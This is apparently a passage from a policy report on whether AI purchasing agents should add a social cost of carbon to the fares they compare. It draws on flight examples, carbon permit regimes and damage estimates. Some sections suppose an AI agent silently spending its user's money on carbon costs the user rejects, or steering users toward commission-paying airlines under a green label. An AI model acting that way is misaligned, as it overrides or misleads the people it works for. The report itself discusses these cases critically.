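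Whether the harm from a flight is separable depends again on offsets. If the traveller can reliably cancel 0.4 tonnes for $4, it is separable, and the agent should save the $60 and leave the traveller to buy the offset. If they can't, the choice of flight is their only practical chance to avoid the harm.

### The top-up

Under any of these arguments, an agent should add only the social cost of carbon minus any carbon price its principal already pays.

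Suppose the fares are still $400 and $460, but each now includes the cost of permits at $80 a tonne, leaving a top-up of $110 a tonne. The 0.4 tonnes saved by choosing flight B then count for $44, less than the extra $60 in fare, so the shadow-pricing agent books flight A.

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Fare before permits | $328 | $420 |
| Permits at $80 a tonne | $72 | $40 |
| Fare the traveller sees | $400 | $460 |
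| Top-up at $110 a tonne | $99 | $55 |
| Fare plus top-up | $499 | $515 |

Before permits, flight B costs $92 more than flight A. The traveller sees a gap of only $60 because B needs $32 less in permits, so the fares already include part of the benefit of B's lower emissions. An agent that added the full $190 a tonne would count that part twice. It would book B, and society would spend $92 to avoid $76 of harm. This assumes the booking reduces emissions, which it may not do under a fixed cap on permits. With an $80 permit price in the fares, B is worth booking only if the social cost of carbon is above $230 a tonne.

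To apply this rule, the agent has to know three things that the fare doesn't show: the permit price, how much of the flight's emissions the permit system covers, and how much of the cost the airline passes on. If the system covered only half of each flight's emissions, the traveller would in effect pay $40 a tonne. The top-up would then be $150, and the two flights' totals would be equal. An agent that can't find out what the fare includes could calculate the totals both ways and ask the traveller only if the answer changes.

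A legal price can also be higher than the estimated harm, which makes the top-up negative. In the earlier case of a $190 tax and a harm of $100, the tax makes flight A cost $571 and flight B $555, and the traveller wastefully takes B. A top-up of minus $90 a tonne brings the totals to $490 and $510, so an agent that applied it consistently would have the traveller pay $16 more for the dirtier flight. Hardly any traveller would accept that, and a duty not to harm gives nobody a reason to pay extra to emit more. A designer who relies on that duty would not let the top-up fall below zero.

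### When a rough estimate is better than none

The Broome lecture treats uncertainty about the harm as a reason to avoid calculating it. Defenders of a shadow price answer that leaving the harm out is usually a bigger mistake than getting it somewhat wrong. That depends on how wrong the estimate is. Leaving the harm out counts it as zero, so a positive estimate is closer to the truth only if it is less than twice the actual harm.

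Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, no legal price applies, and an agent uses an estimate of $190. The agent will wrongly choose the cleaner option when it costs an extra $100 to $190 per tonne saved, wasting at most $90 a tonne. An agent that uses zero will wrongly reject the cleaner option when it costs up to $100 extra per tonne, allowing up to $100 a tonne of avoidable harm. The two agents do about equally badly.

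If the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions varies evenly across bookings, the average loss grows with the square of the gap between the price an agent uses and the true harm per tonne. An agent that uses $190 then does better than one that uses zero whenever the true harm is above $95, so the estimate could be almost double the true harm and still be worth using.

The margin shrinks once the law sets a price. With $80 a tonne already in the fares, the legal-price agent acts on $80 and the agent with the top-up acts on $190. The top-up improves decisions only if the true harm is above the halfway point of $135, and the EPA's lower figure is $120. The case for using a rough estimate is much stronger where emitting carbon is free than where permits are already expensive.

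An estimate that is too high also wastes the traveller's money, while one that is too low leaves strangers to suffer more damage. *Shadow cost of carbon*, a page of standard inputs for cost-benefit studies in aviation, describes such figures as inexact by definition but recommends them for judging a project's full social and economic value. It also states that its figure isn't an optimal value for any policy instrument.

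This argument works against people who accept that an agent may count harm to others but think it should wait for a reliable number. It does not refute the view that an agent should leave carbon out because the decision belongs to a legislature.

### Banks and companies that use shadow prices

Several large institutions have not waited for the law to set a carbon price. The European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, has used carbon prices to assess projects since the 1990s. According to *European Investment Bank*, a page that the climate think tank E3G last updated in April 2025, the bank's price rises to €250 a tonne by 2030 and €800 by 2050. If a euro is worth at least a dollar, a booking agent that used €250 would choose flight B even if the fares already included the $80 permit price.

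The European Investment Bank uses a carbon price to help decide whether a project passes its economic test. The test compares the project's costs and benefits to society with what would happen without it, and a high carbon price makes it harder for a heavily emitting project to pass. The bank's *Climate Bank Roadmap Phase 2* (2025) keeps this test for larger investment loans through 2030 and says the bank will review the values periodically. E3G adds that the bank takes into account any carbon price already included in consumers' electricity prices, which is close to the top-up rule.

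A second public lender, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, uses lower figures. E3G's *European Bank for Reconstruction and Development* lists them as €101 a tonne for 2022, €179 by 2030 and €602 by 2050. The bank uses them to test the economic viability of projects that its general screening hasn't already settled. The World Bank leaves the decision to its managers and board.

These are precedents for using a shadow price, but not for using the social cost of carbon. Both European banks take their values from scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 degrees, so their figures, like the New South Wales Treasury's, reflect a target rather than an estimate of harm. E3G reports that the European Investment Bank also uses a higher price to assess low-carbon projects than conventional ones. That may make sense for a bank that wants to speed up the low-carbon transition, but a tonne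 of emissions does the same harm whichever kind of project produces it.

The banks also limit the exercise to large projects. E3G gives the European Investment Bank's threshold as 20,000 tonnes a year, although the campaign group Counter Balance reported in a June 2026 letter that the bank had adopted a new one early that year. A single booking is tiny by comparison, but 50,000 bookings with the same 0.4-tonne difference add up to 20,000 tonnes, and a widely used travel agent could easily handle that many.

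Some companies go further and charge their own departments for emissions. Microsoft introduced an internal carbon fee in 2012, which its business units pay from their budgets. Because the units actually pay it, the fee isn't strictly a shadow price, and it gives managers a direct reason to care about their emissions.

All these institutions impose the carbon price on themselves. When a bank's governing bodies choose a price, the bank gives up loans it might otherwise have made, and Microsoft's departments pay the fee its executives choose. Borrowers feel the effects of a bank's policy, but they can look for another lender, and they know the bank has goals of its own. A developer that builds a price of $190 a tonne into an AI travel agent imposes it on users, who pay for the more expensive flights and may believe the agent is working only for them. A company that gives its own travel agent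 a carbon price is the closest counterpart to the banks, and few people would object to that.

Broome's account supports the same conclusion. He argues that governments do have to weigh costs and benefits, because they have enough money to fight both tuberculosis and climate change. A public bank can claim to do part of that job. An AI developer may influence as many decisions as a small government does, but it would be spending its users' money.

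### Spending someone else's money

A traveller may believe that climate change is a job for governments, or that people owe nothing to strangers a century from now. Supporters of applying a social cost of carbon need to explain why an agent should spend $60 of that traveller's money on a duty the traveller rejects.

Mejia approaches this question by asking which duties pass from principals to their agents. Some duties, such as the duty not to murder, leave no choice about when or how to comply. An agent can't violate these on a principal's behalf. Other duties, such as charity, leave people free to choose whom to help and how much to give. These stay with the principal, because people differ in their means and sympathies, and because choosing a cause partly expresses who they are.

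Pollution can fall in the strict group. Mejia discusses Texaco's oil extraction in Ecuador, a case he takes from another business ethicist, Denis Arnold. Arnold describes dead livestock and high levels of carcinogens in drinking water, but believes the company complied with the law. Mejia argues that no decent shareholder would feel entitled to profits made that way, so the managers had no right to pursue them. He faults Hart and Zingales for making managers' duties depend on what shareholders happen to want, since a client's indifference doesn't make a wrongful harm permissible.

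But emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide is very different from poisoning water. Mejia himself thinks a bare duty not to harm is too broad, since companies are allowed to put rivals out of business by selling better products at lower prices. And even if everyone has a strict duty to deal with their emissions, people seem to have some choice in how they meet it. One traveller flies less often, while another has already bought offsets for the whole year. Booking flight B for the second traveller would make them pay twice for the same harm, so an agent has a reason to ask before spending much.

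How much the agent would spend also matters. Broome thinks that even the weak duty of goodness requires people to cut emissions when doing so is almost no burden, such as by turning off the light when they leave a room. If flight B cost $2 more than flight A, the traveller would pay $5 per tonne saved, and an agent could reasonably book B and mention it afterwards. At $60 more, the objection succeeds against an agent that says nothing, but not against one that shows both options and lets the traveller decide.

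Hart and Zingales raise a related worry that managers might present self-serving choices as ethical ones if owners let them pursue goals that are hard to measure. An AI travel agent could likewise steer people toward an airline that pays the agent's developer a commission and call the flight greener. A fixed price per tonne gives some protection against this, because anyone can check the calculation if the agent shows the fares, the emissions and the price it used.

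### Why price carbon alone?

Flights also cause noise and air pollution, and some trips benefit people who don't pay for them. Counting only carbon can look arbitrary, and the earlier example of a night flight over a city showed that it can lead to a worse choice. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, raises a general form of this objection to Heath, who takes his rules from a model of perfect competition, while real markets have many failures at once.

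The problem is smaller for some decisions than for others. In the original example, choosing flight B produces a net gain of $16, so leaving out other effects leads to the wrong choice only if together they favour flight A by more than $16. Air pollution probably doesn't favour A, because a flight that burns less fuel usually pollutes the air less, so an agent that ignores it will tend to choose B too rarely. Noise could favour either flight, and the agent often won't know which.

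The case for counting the social cost of carbon without also counting benefits to other people is much stronger when an agent is choosing between similar options than when it is deciding what someone should do. Two flights to the same city take the traveller to the same relatives or conference, so the benefits to others are mostly the same. Deciding whether the trip should happen at all can also determine whether others benefit. A medical researcher's trip may eventually help patients who never hear of it, and an agent that counted the carbon but not the help would recommend video calls too often.

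The European Investment Bank avoids the charge of selectivity by counting a wider range of costs and benefits. Its guide, *The Economic Appraisal of Investment Projects at the EIB* (2023), covers those to a project's users, taxpayers and third parties, and accounts for all relevant market failures. A bank can do this for a railway that will take years to build, but a booking agent comparing dozens of flights for one traveller usually has only a fare, a schedule and an emissions figure. At most, the agent could add a warning when it knows that the cleaner flight lands over a city at night.

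## How far legal carbon prices cover the harm

An agent that counts only legal carbon prices treats most of the world's emissions as free. Carbon taxes and permit systems cover just over 29 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank, and would cover about a third if several large emerging economies carried out their plans. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne for the emissions covered. Averaged over all emissions, it is about $6 a tonne, or 3 percent of the EPA's $190 estimate of the social cost of carbon.

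Few emitters pay close to the average. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, find that emitters pay more than $100 a tonne for less than half a percent of the world's carbon dioxide. Norway charges $214, Uruguay $185 and Sweden $150. About another 5 percent is priced between $65 and $90, mostly because of the European Union's permit system. Prices in most carbon markets are below $10, and 71 percent of emissions have no price at all. Ritchie and Rosado also note that median estimates of the harm tend to be above $100 a tonne.

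Some harmful purchases escape carbon pricing almost everywhere. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* covers 79 countries and finds that farm emissions other than carbon dioxide had no carbon price in 2023. If an agent ordered beef for an office lunch that year, the price would have included no carbon charge for methane from cattle raised in any of those countries.

The average price has doubled in ten years. If it kept doubling every decade, it would still take more than 30 years to reach $190.

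### One instruction in several countries

If a company tells its purchasing agents in Europe, China and North America to buy the cheapest legal option, they will count carbon very differently.

In the EU, power stations have to buy nearly all their carbon permits, which averaged €84 a tonne in 2023, so the price of electricity includes much of the cost of its carbon. The EU's border charge applies a similar price to imports of goods such as steel and cement. An agent buying foreign steel for a European factory therefore pays for the carbon, while an agent buying from the same mill for a factory elsewhere may not.

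Carbon prices for heating and road fuel are less settled. Climate Catalyst's *Made in Europe, flying worldwide* describes ETS2, a separate permit system that the EU has created for these fuels but delayed. Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026) reports that eight member states oppose further delays to the expanded market. Germany and Austria already have national systems that cover these fuels, so agents buying heating fuel on opposite sides of an EU border can face different carbon prices.

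China's national carbon market started with power stations and has expanded to steel, cement and aluminium. Its permits cost about $10 a tonne, but the buyer of a product may pay much less than that if a system sets targets for emissions per unit of output instead of capping total emissions. Such systems account for 70 percent of the emissions under permit systems, according to the OECD. Suppose a power station emits 0.9 tonnes for every megawatt-hour it generates and gets free permits for 0.8 tonnes. It has to buy permits for only the remaining 0.1 tonnes, which costs $1. A customer who uses one more megawatt-hour then pays $1 for 0.9 tonnes of emissions, or about $1.10 a tonne.

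The $10 permit price still gives the station a reason to become cleaner, because each tonne it avoids per megawatt-hour saves it $10. But it gives customers hardly any reason to use less electricity. If a shadow-pricing agent subtracted the full $10 from its estimate of the harm, it would be deducting a cost that isn't in the customer's bill.

The United States has no federal carbon price, but California and Washington run permit systems, and a group of eastern states shares one called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. S&P Global put that group's permits at a record $29.97 per short ton in April 2026, or about $33 a tonne. An agent buying electricity pays some of that cost in a member state but none in a state without a carbon price.

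### When a government drops its price

Canada cut its federal charge on fuel to zero in April 2025. Global carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent that year, largely because of the cut, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

Suppose a Canadian firm's agent rents a van every month. Before any carbon charge, a hybrid costs C$12 more than a diesel van, including fuel, and emits 0.2 tonnes less. A charge of C$80 a tonne would add C$16 more to the diesel van's cost than to the hybrid's, so the agent would rent the hybrid in March. In April, with the charge gone, it would rent the diesel van, even though its instructions were the same and the extra 0.2 tonnes would do as much damage as in March.

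A shadow-pricing agent that follows the top-up rule would rent the hybrid in both months, because when the charge disappears, the agent raises its top-up by C$80 per tonne and the total stays the same. A defender of legal prices would object that an elected government decided drivers should stop paying the charge, and the agent has put it back on the firm's bookings.

Virginia belonged to the eastern states' permit system until former Governor Glenn Youngkin withdrew it, and S&P Global reported in April 2026 that the state was preparing to rejoin. An agent choosing where to run a company's computers would find Virginia's electricity relatively cheaper after the state left the system and more expensive after it rejoined, even if the power stations burned the same fuel throughout.

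### Which flights carry a carbon price

The EU's permit system mainly covers flights within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and from there to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Airlines used to get many of their permits free but have had to pay for all of them since the start of 2026, according to AeroXplorer's *EU ETS Aviation Could Expand in 2029*. Flights from Europe to the rest of the world are exempt. In their *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026), campaign groups and companies complain that this leaves out the vast majority of emissions from European aviation.

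Those longer flights fall under CORSIA, an offsetting scheme run by the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* explains that from 2028 airlines will have to buy offsets only for emissions above 85 percent of their 2019 level. Qualifying credits have traded at $15 to $22 a tonne, according to *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion*. An airline that emits 10 percent more than in 2019 must therefore offset 25 of every 110 tonnes. At $22 a credit, this averages $5 a tonne over all its emissions.

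CORSIA covers only some international routes, which account for about 60 percent of international aviation's carbon dioxide, according to an industry-linked group cited by Euronews (2026). It excludes domestic flights, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles carries no CORSIA charge, and there is no federal carbon price on it either.

None of these prices would change the booking in the original flight example, because flight B becomes cheaper only above $150 a tonne. But suppose B costs just $25 more than A before any carbon cost, and the emissions are still 0.9 and 0.5 tonnes. If airlines pass their carbon costs on in full, an instruction to book the cheapest ticket gives these results:

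| Route | Carbon price in the fare, per tonne | Flight A | Flight B | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | $0 | $400 | $425 | A |
| From the EU to the United States | $5 | $404.50 | $427.50 | A |
| Within the EU | $80 | $472 | $465 | B |

An agent that topped up each price to $190 would compare $571 with $520 on every route and always book B. The legal-price agent books B only within the EU, where the legal price is less than half of $190. A legal price can therefore produce the right booking without matching the harm, as long as it is high enough to offset the difference in fares, which here takes $62.50 a tonne.

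The rules for the routes in the table could soon change. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed extending the permit system, from 2029, to flights that leave the European Economic Area and land within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's geographic centre. Airlines would then need permits for flights from Lisbon to Istanbul, but not to New York. Where CORSIA also applies, airlines could deduct its cost, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised emissions trading system*.

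The Commission proposed this after concluding that CORSIA was not yet strong enough. ICAO (2026) objects that the extension would duplicate its own scheme and undermine the only global measure for international flights. The European Parliament and member states can still amend the proposal. GreenAir News reports that even if they pass it unchanged, the Commission will reassess CORSIA in 2032 and could then extend the permit system to all departing flights or limit it again to flights within the area. An agent that looks only at fares might switch to the cleaner flight to Istanbul in 2029 and switch back a few years later.

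### What a permit price measures

The EU's permit price is the highest among the large systems, but it is not Europe's estimate of the harm. In 2023 it ranged from about €66 to €97 a tonne, according to the OECD. It moved because traders changed their expectations of how scarce permits would be, while the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide did not change by nearly as much.

Under an emissions cap, the permit price settles near the cost of the last cut needed to meet the cap. If a recession closes factories, firms need fewer permits and the price falls, although each remaining tonne does as much harm as before. The price would equal the harm only if legislators set the cap at the point where cutting one more tonne costs as much as the damage it avoids. They would need an estimate of the damage to find that point, and would have to keep adjusting the cap as costs changed.

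In the eastern states, prices rose to a record as traders prepared for Virginia's return, which would change both the supply of permits and the demand for them. In Europe, politics may push prices down. *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that the Commission's July proposals would cut emissions under the cap more slowly from 2031 and let companies receive free permits for longer. The campaign group WWF and other analysts expect about 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions as a result. By November, a leaked compromise aimed to shield industry further from rising carbon costs, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

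If a looser cap lowers the permit price, an agent that counts only legal carbon prices will give less weight to emissions when the law allows more of them. This is consistent with following the legislature. Using the permit price also helps meet the cap, because it leads emitters to make cuts wherever they are cheapest.

Using a free permit still costs an airline the market price, because it could have sold the permit instead. The OECD therefore distinguishes the marginal rate, the cost of emitting one more tonne, from the average rate a firm pays on all its emissions. In 2023 European industry got about 78 percent of its permits free, which cut its average permit cost from €84 to about €19 a tonne. The marginal rate usually matters more for a choice between two products. China's system differs because firms there get more free permits by producing more.

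### Fuel taxes, standards and subsidies

Governments also charge for emissions through taxes that aren't called carbon prices, such as fuel taxes. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of 23 cents a litre works like a carbon price of $100 a tonne. The OECD adds fuel taxes to carbon taxes and permit prices and calls the total the effective carbon rate. In the 79 countries it covered in 2023, 27 percent of emissions had a carbon tax or permit price, but 44 percent had a positive effective rate.

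Fuel taxes raise the average price even more than they raise the share of emissions covered. For the 71 countries that the OECD has tracked since 2018, multiplying each measure's average rate by the share of emissions it covers gives about €5 a tonne for carbon taxes and permits together. Fuel taxes add €13. The total of €18 is more than three times the price from carbon taxes and permits alone, but only around a tenth of the EPA's estimate.

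Most of that extra charge falls on drivers. The effective rate on road transport in the EU averaged €207 a tonne, above the EPA's figure, and in Germany it reached €269. Even in China, where the national carbon market leaves out road fuel, drivers paid €79. The rates on coal are much lower, averaging less than €4 a tonne where governments tax it and about €13 where they require permits. Coal produces 46 percent of carbon dioxide from energy in the OECD's data, and a third of those emissions have no price. In off-road transport, which includes aviation, 44 percent of emissions have no price.

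An agent that applies a social cost of carbon has to decide whether a fuel tax counts as a carbon price. If it counts all of Germany's petrol tax as a payment for carbon, it should add nothing to the cost of a rental car's petrol, but if it ignores the tax, it should add the full $190 a tonne. An agent that counts only legal carbon prices doesn't have to make this decision, because the tax is already in the price at the pump.

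It seems right to count a fuel tax towards climate damage only after subtracting the other costs of driving. Drivers wear out roads, delay one another, cause accidents and pollute the air, and fuel taxes are partly a charge for all this. Suppose a fuel tax works out at $250 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and these other costs come to $150. That leaves $100 towards climate damage of $190, so the agent should add $90. If the other costs come to $250 or more, the tax covers no climate damage and the agent should add the full $190. The OECD's rates can't settle how much to add, because they measure what drivers pay per tonne, not the other costs that payment has to cover.

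Efficiency standards are even harder to convert into a price. When a standard applies to the average car a manufacturer sells, the manufacturer has to offset inefficient models with efficient ones, and may raise the price of the former and discount the latter. An agent buying a car will see part of the standard's effect in those prices, but an agent planning a journey in a car the principal already owns won't, because the standard adds nothing to the cost of driving another kilometre. The OECD's effective rates don't include standards.

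Fossil fuel subsidies act as negative carbon prices. A government subsidy that cuts the price of petrol by 23 cents a litre is equivalent to a carbon price of minus $100 a tonne. If the government also charges a carbon tax of $20 a tonne, the net price is minus $80, but a government database that lists only the tax will show a positive price. An agent that estimates the harm at $190 a tonne would have to add $270 a tonne, including $80 to cancel the net subsidy.

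The subsidy affects which options the legal-price agent chooses. Suppose that, without any tax or subsidy, a delivery would cost $100 by petrol van and $96 by electric van, and that the petrol van emits 0.1 tonnes more. A net subsidy of $80 a tonne takes $8 off the petrol van's price, so the agent chooses it at $92. The electric van would have used $4 less in resources, even if the extra emissions did no harm.

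## How the social cost of carbon is estimated and why the results differ

This report has so far used the EPA's estimate of $190 for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but other estimates run from about $30 to more than $2,500. An agent would book flight A if it applied the lowest estimate and flight B if it applied the highest. The estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much warming will shrink the world economy and how much a loss in the distant future should count today.

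### From one tonne to a price

Economists usually estimate the social cost of carbon with an integrated assessment model, which links a simplified climate to a simplified world economy. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe four steps:

1. Project the world's population, income and emissions.
2. Run a climate model on those emissions, then run it again with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide, and compare the temperatures.
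3. Turn the warming in each run into economic losses with a damage function.
4. Discount each year's extra loss to a present value and add up the years.

Their own model, called GIVE, runs from 2020 to 2300. In its median projections, world population peaks at 11 billion around 2130, income per person grows by an average of 0.88 percent a year, and net emissions fall to roughly 40 percent of today's level by 2100. The pulse is 0.1 million tonnes of carbon, emitted in 2020, and the modellers divide the extra damage by the size of the pulse. In symbols:

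SCC = Σ *D*ₜ × *M*ₜ, summed over every year *t* from 2020 to 2300

*M*ₜ is the damage that one more tonne causes in year *t*, and *D*ₜ is the discount factor, today's value of a dollar lost in that year.

DICE, a model that William Nordhaus first developed around 1990, has a simple damage function. In the latest version, from *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), losses grow with the square of warming since preindustrial times, reaching 3.1 percent of world output at 3 °C and 7 percent at 4.5 °C. A little extra warming therefore does twice as much damage at 3 °C as at 1.5 °C, so the harm from one traveller's tonne depends on how much everyone else emits. Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 if current policies continue, but $50 if governments adopt the policy with the highest net benefit.

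Under current policies, the DICE figure rises from $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 to $78 for 2025 and $175 for 2050, because the world gets warmer and has more output to lose. An agent that books flights in 2026 using an estimate for 2020 will therefore underestimate the harm, even if the estimate was right for 2020.

### How discounting changes the number

Much of the damage from a tonne comes decades after it is emitted. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Sukhoi 2026) cites a Stanford study estimating that a tonne emitted in 1990 will have done about ten times as much damage by 2100 as it had by 2020. Small changes in the discount rate therefore have large effects on the estimate. The table below shows what $100 of harm a century from now is worth today, and the social cost DICE gives for a tonne emitted in 2020 when Barrage and Nordhaus hold the discount rate constant.

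| Discount rate | Today's value of $100 of harm in a century | Social cost of carbon in DICE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $36.97 | $485 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $176 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $87 |
| 5% | $0.76 | $32 |
| 7% | $0.12 | No run at this rate |

Flight B is worth booking only if the social cost of carbon is above $150 a tonne, so with the same damage function, the agent would choose B at a 2 percent discount rate and A at 3 percent.

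Modellers usually derive the rate from the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *ρ* (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, and *η* (eta) is the percentage by which its value falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. Rennert and colleagues use 0.2 percent for *ρ* and 1.24 for *η*. If consumption grows by 1.45 percent a year, the discount rate is then 0.2 + 1.24 × 1.45, or about 2 percent.

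Nobody knows how fast incomes will grow, so GIVE calculates a separate discount factor for each of its possible futures. With these values of *ρ* and *η*, $100 of harm to people in 2120 counts as $21 if they are three times as rich as people were in 2020, and as $82 if they are no richer. Most of the discounting in GIVE therefore comes from the forecast that the people harmed will be richer, and only a little from pure time preference.

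Barrage and Nordhaus start from a much higher discount rate, 4.5 percent, which falls over time. They take a risk-free return of 2 percent and add half of the 5 percent premium that investors earn on risky assets. They add this because cutting emissions, like most investments, probably pays off best when the economy does well, which makes it less valuable as insurance. The same method would give a starting rate of 2 percent if the payoff were unrelated to the state of the economy, and 7 percent if it were as risky as the average investment. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for choosing half is thin.

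### Four estimates

DICE's $66 is the lowest of four prominent recent estimates. Rennert and colleagues ran GIVE 10,000 times, each time drawing different values for economic growth, emissions, the climate's response and some of the damages. Their main figure, $185, is the average of the results, 90 percent of which fell between $44 and $413. Deaths from heat, less the deaths that milder cold prevents, account for $90 of the $185 and farming for $84. Energy for heating and cooling buildings adds $9, and sea-level rise $2.

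Rennert and colleagues also broke down the increase from $44, the estimate from an older version of DICE, to their own $185. New projections and climate modelling raised the figure to $59, and new damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the starting discount rate from 3 to 2 percent then more than doubled it, to $185.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and surveyed experts, who thought the published figures were too low because of what the models left out. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict an estimate from its assumptions, and used it to generate estimates under the assumptions the experts preferred. These average $283, with 90 percent between $32 and $874. In the working-paper version, half are below $185, so a minority of very high values pulls up the average.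 Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, also corrected published estimates for assumptions out of line with research on climate impacts, discounting and attitudes to risk, and likewise got a higher figure than the literature reports. Both papers make better use of existing studies, but neither adds new measurements of damage.

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, put the social cost of carbon above $1,200, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. They looked at years when the whole planet was unusually warm or cool for natural reasons, such as El Niño, solar cycles and volcanic eruptions, and used data on 173 countries since 1960 to track world output afterwards. They find that a temperature shock, scaled up to 1 °C, lowers output per person by 14 percent after six years. The extra warmth partly fades during those years, and after adjusting for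 this they conclude that a permanent rise of 1 °C would lower output by more than 20 percent. They then use a model of economic growth to convert the losses into a social cost of carbon.

| Estimate | Method | Central figure, per tonne | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | DICE with current policies | $66 | $32 to $485, for constant discount rates from 5% to 1% |
| Rennert and colleagues | GIVE, with four kinds of damage | $185 | $44 to $413, covering 90% of model runs |
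| Moore and colleagues | Published estimates adjusted to fit experts' views | $283 | $32 to $874, covering 90% of the adjusted estimates |
| Bilal and Känzig | Global temperature shocks and a growth model | Above $1,200 | $399 to $2,015, a 95% confidence interval |

The ranges measure different things. The DICE range comes from changing the discount rate. Rennert and colleagues keep the starting rate at 2 percent and vary the science and the economics. Bilal and Känzig's interval reflects the statistical error in their estimate of how temperature affects output, but not the possibility that their method is wrong.

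### What better evidence could settle

Bilal and Känzig's figure is far above the others because they use global temperature. Most earlier studies test whether a country's economy does worse in years when it is unusually hot there. To rule out other causes, such as a world recession, these studies subtract whatever happens to all countries in the same year. But this also removes part of the damage if a warm ocean brings droughts and storms to many countries at once. When Bilal and Känzig apply their own method to local temperatures, they get $149 a tonne, and the result is not statistically significant. They find that global temperature shocks are followed by more extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which together explain about half of the effect on output.

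Climate damages are hard to estimate from past temperature shocks because there is only one planet to observe, and its natural shocks are much smaller than 1 °C. In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue that historical data can't reliably show how large the damages are. They object that Bilal and Känzig's method treats a tenth of a degree from El Niño as equivalent to a tenth of a degree from climate change. El Niño also shifts rainfall and winds, so temperature may not have caused some of the lost output. Curtin reports that the results for the 173 countries are sensitive to how the analysis treats El Niño. Bilal and Känzig say they get comparable estimates when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

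A second dataset, covering 43 countries since 1860, holds up better in Curtin and Burgess's tests, but it leaves out many of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Bilal and Känzig's estimate has also varied. Harvard (2024) reported it as $1,056, while another version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* gives $1,367 and puts the loss of output from 1 °C of warming at only 12 percent. The published article implies that world output per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. That is hard to believe, although Bilal and Känzig answer that such a loss could go unnoticed because it built up slowly. Their work gives good reason to take very high damages seriously, but it does not reliably support a single price.

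Studies of local temperature also have problems. Curtin and Burgess found that removing six of more than 6,000 observations from a well-known 2015 study weakened its estimated effect by about a quarter. These observations were economic disasters and booms that happened to fall in unusually hot or cold years. For example, Rwanda's genocide took place in a hot year, so in an analysis that pools countries, it affects the forecast of heat's effect on the United States.

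One prominent study of climate damages has been retracted. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), projected in *Nature* in 2024 that climate change would lower incomes by 19 percent within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions. The political scientist Pielke writes in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that the estimates collapsed when critics removed data from one country, Uzbekistan. The researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected their data and method. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, so the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025 and plan to submit a new version.

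The retraction mattered most to central banks, because a network of them had just built the study into its climate scenarios, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* explains. The retraction doesn't undermine the $185 estimate, which Rennert and colleagues published two years before the Kotz study, or the $1,200 estimate, for which Bilal and Känzig estimated damages themselves. Pielke argues that the whole literature on temperature and national output has the same weaknesses. But GIVE relies on separate studies of deaths, crops, energy use and coasts, so criticism of research on national output doesn't automatically apply to it.

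GIVE has gaps instead. It leaves out biodiversity, conflict, migration and the productivity of workers, among other things, and Rennert and colleagues expect that filling the gaps would probably raise their estimate. Researchers have begun to do so:

- A study from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography added damage to the ocean, which raised an estimate of $51 a tonne to $97.20, according to Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026). An economist quoted by van Deelen (2026), in *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles*, found the work convincing but wanted more research on how the value of marine ecosystems varies.
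- Kerlin (2026), in *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, put the harm from heat stress at work at $41 for each tonne emitted in 2025.
- Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, find that ignoring seasonal differences in warming understates the damage to economic growth. Including them takes a further 0.05 percentage points off annual growth at mid-century.

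An agent's designer can't just add the $46 for the ocean and the $41 for heat stress to GIVE's $185, because the studies use different models and may count some of the same losses. The heat study's 90 percent interval, for example, runs from $1 to $108, and its model gave a lower total than before even with the new damage included, according to Ерёмина (2026), in *Как жара и производительность труда меняют расчёт ущерба от CO₂*.

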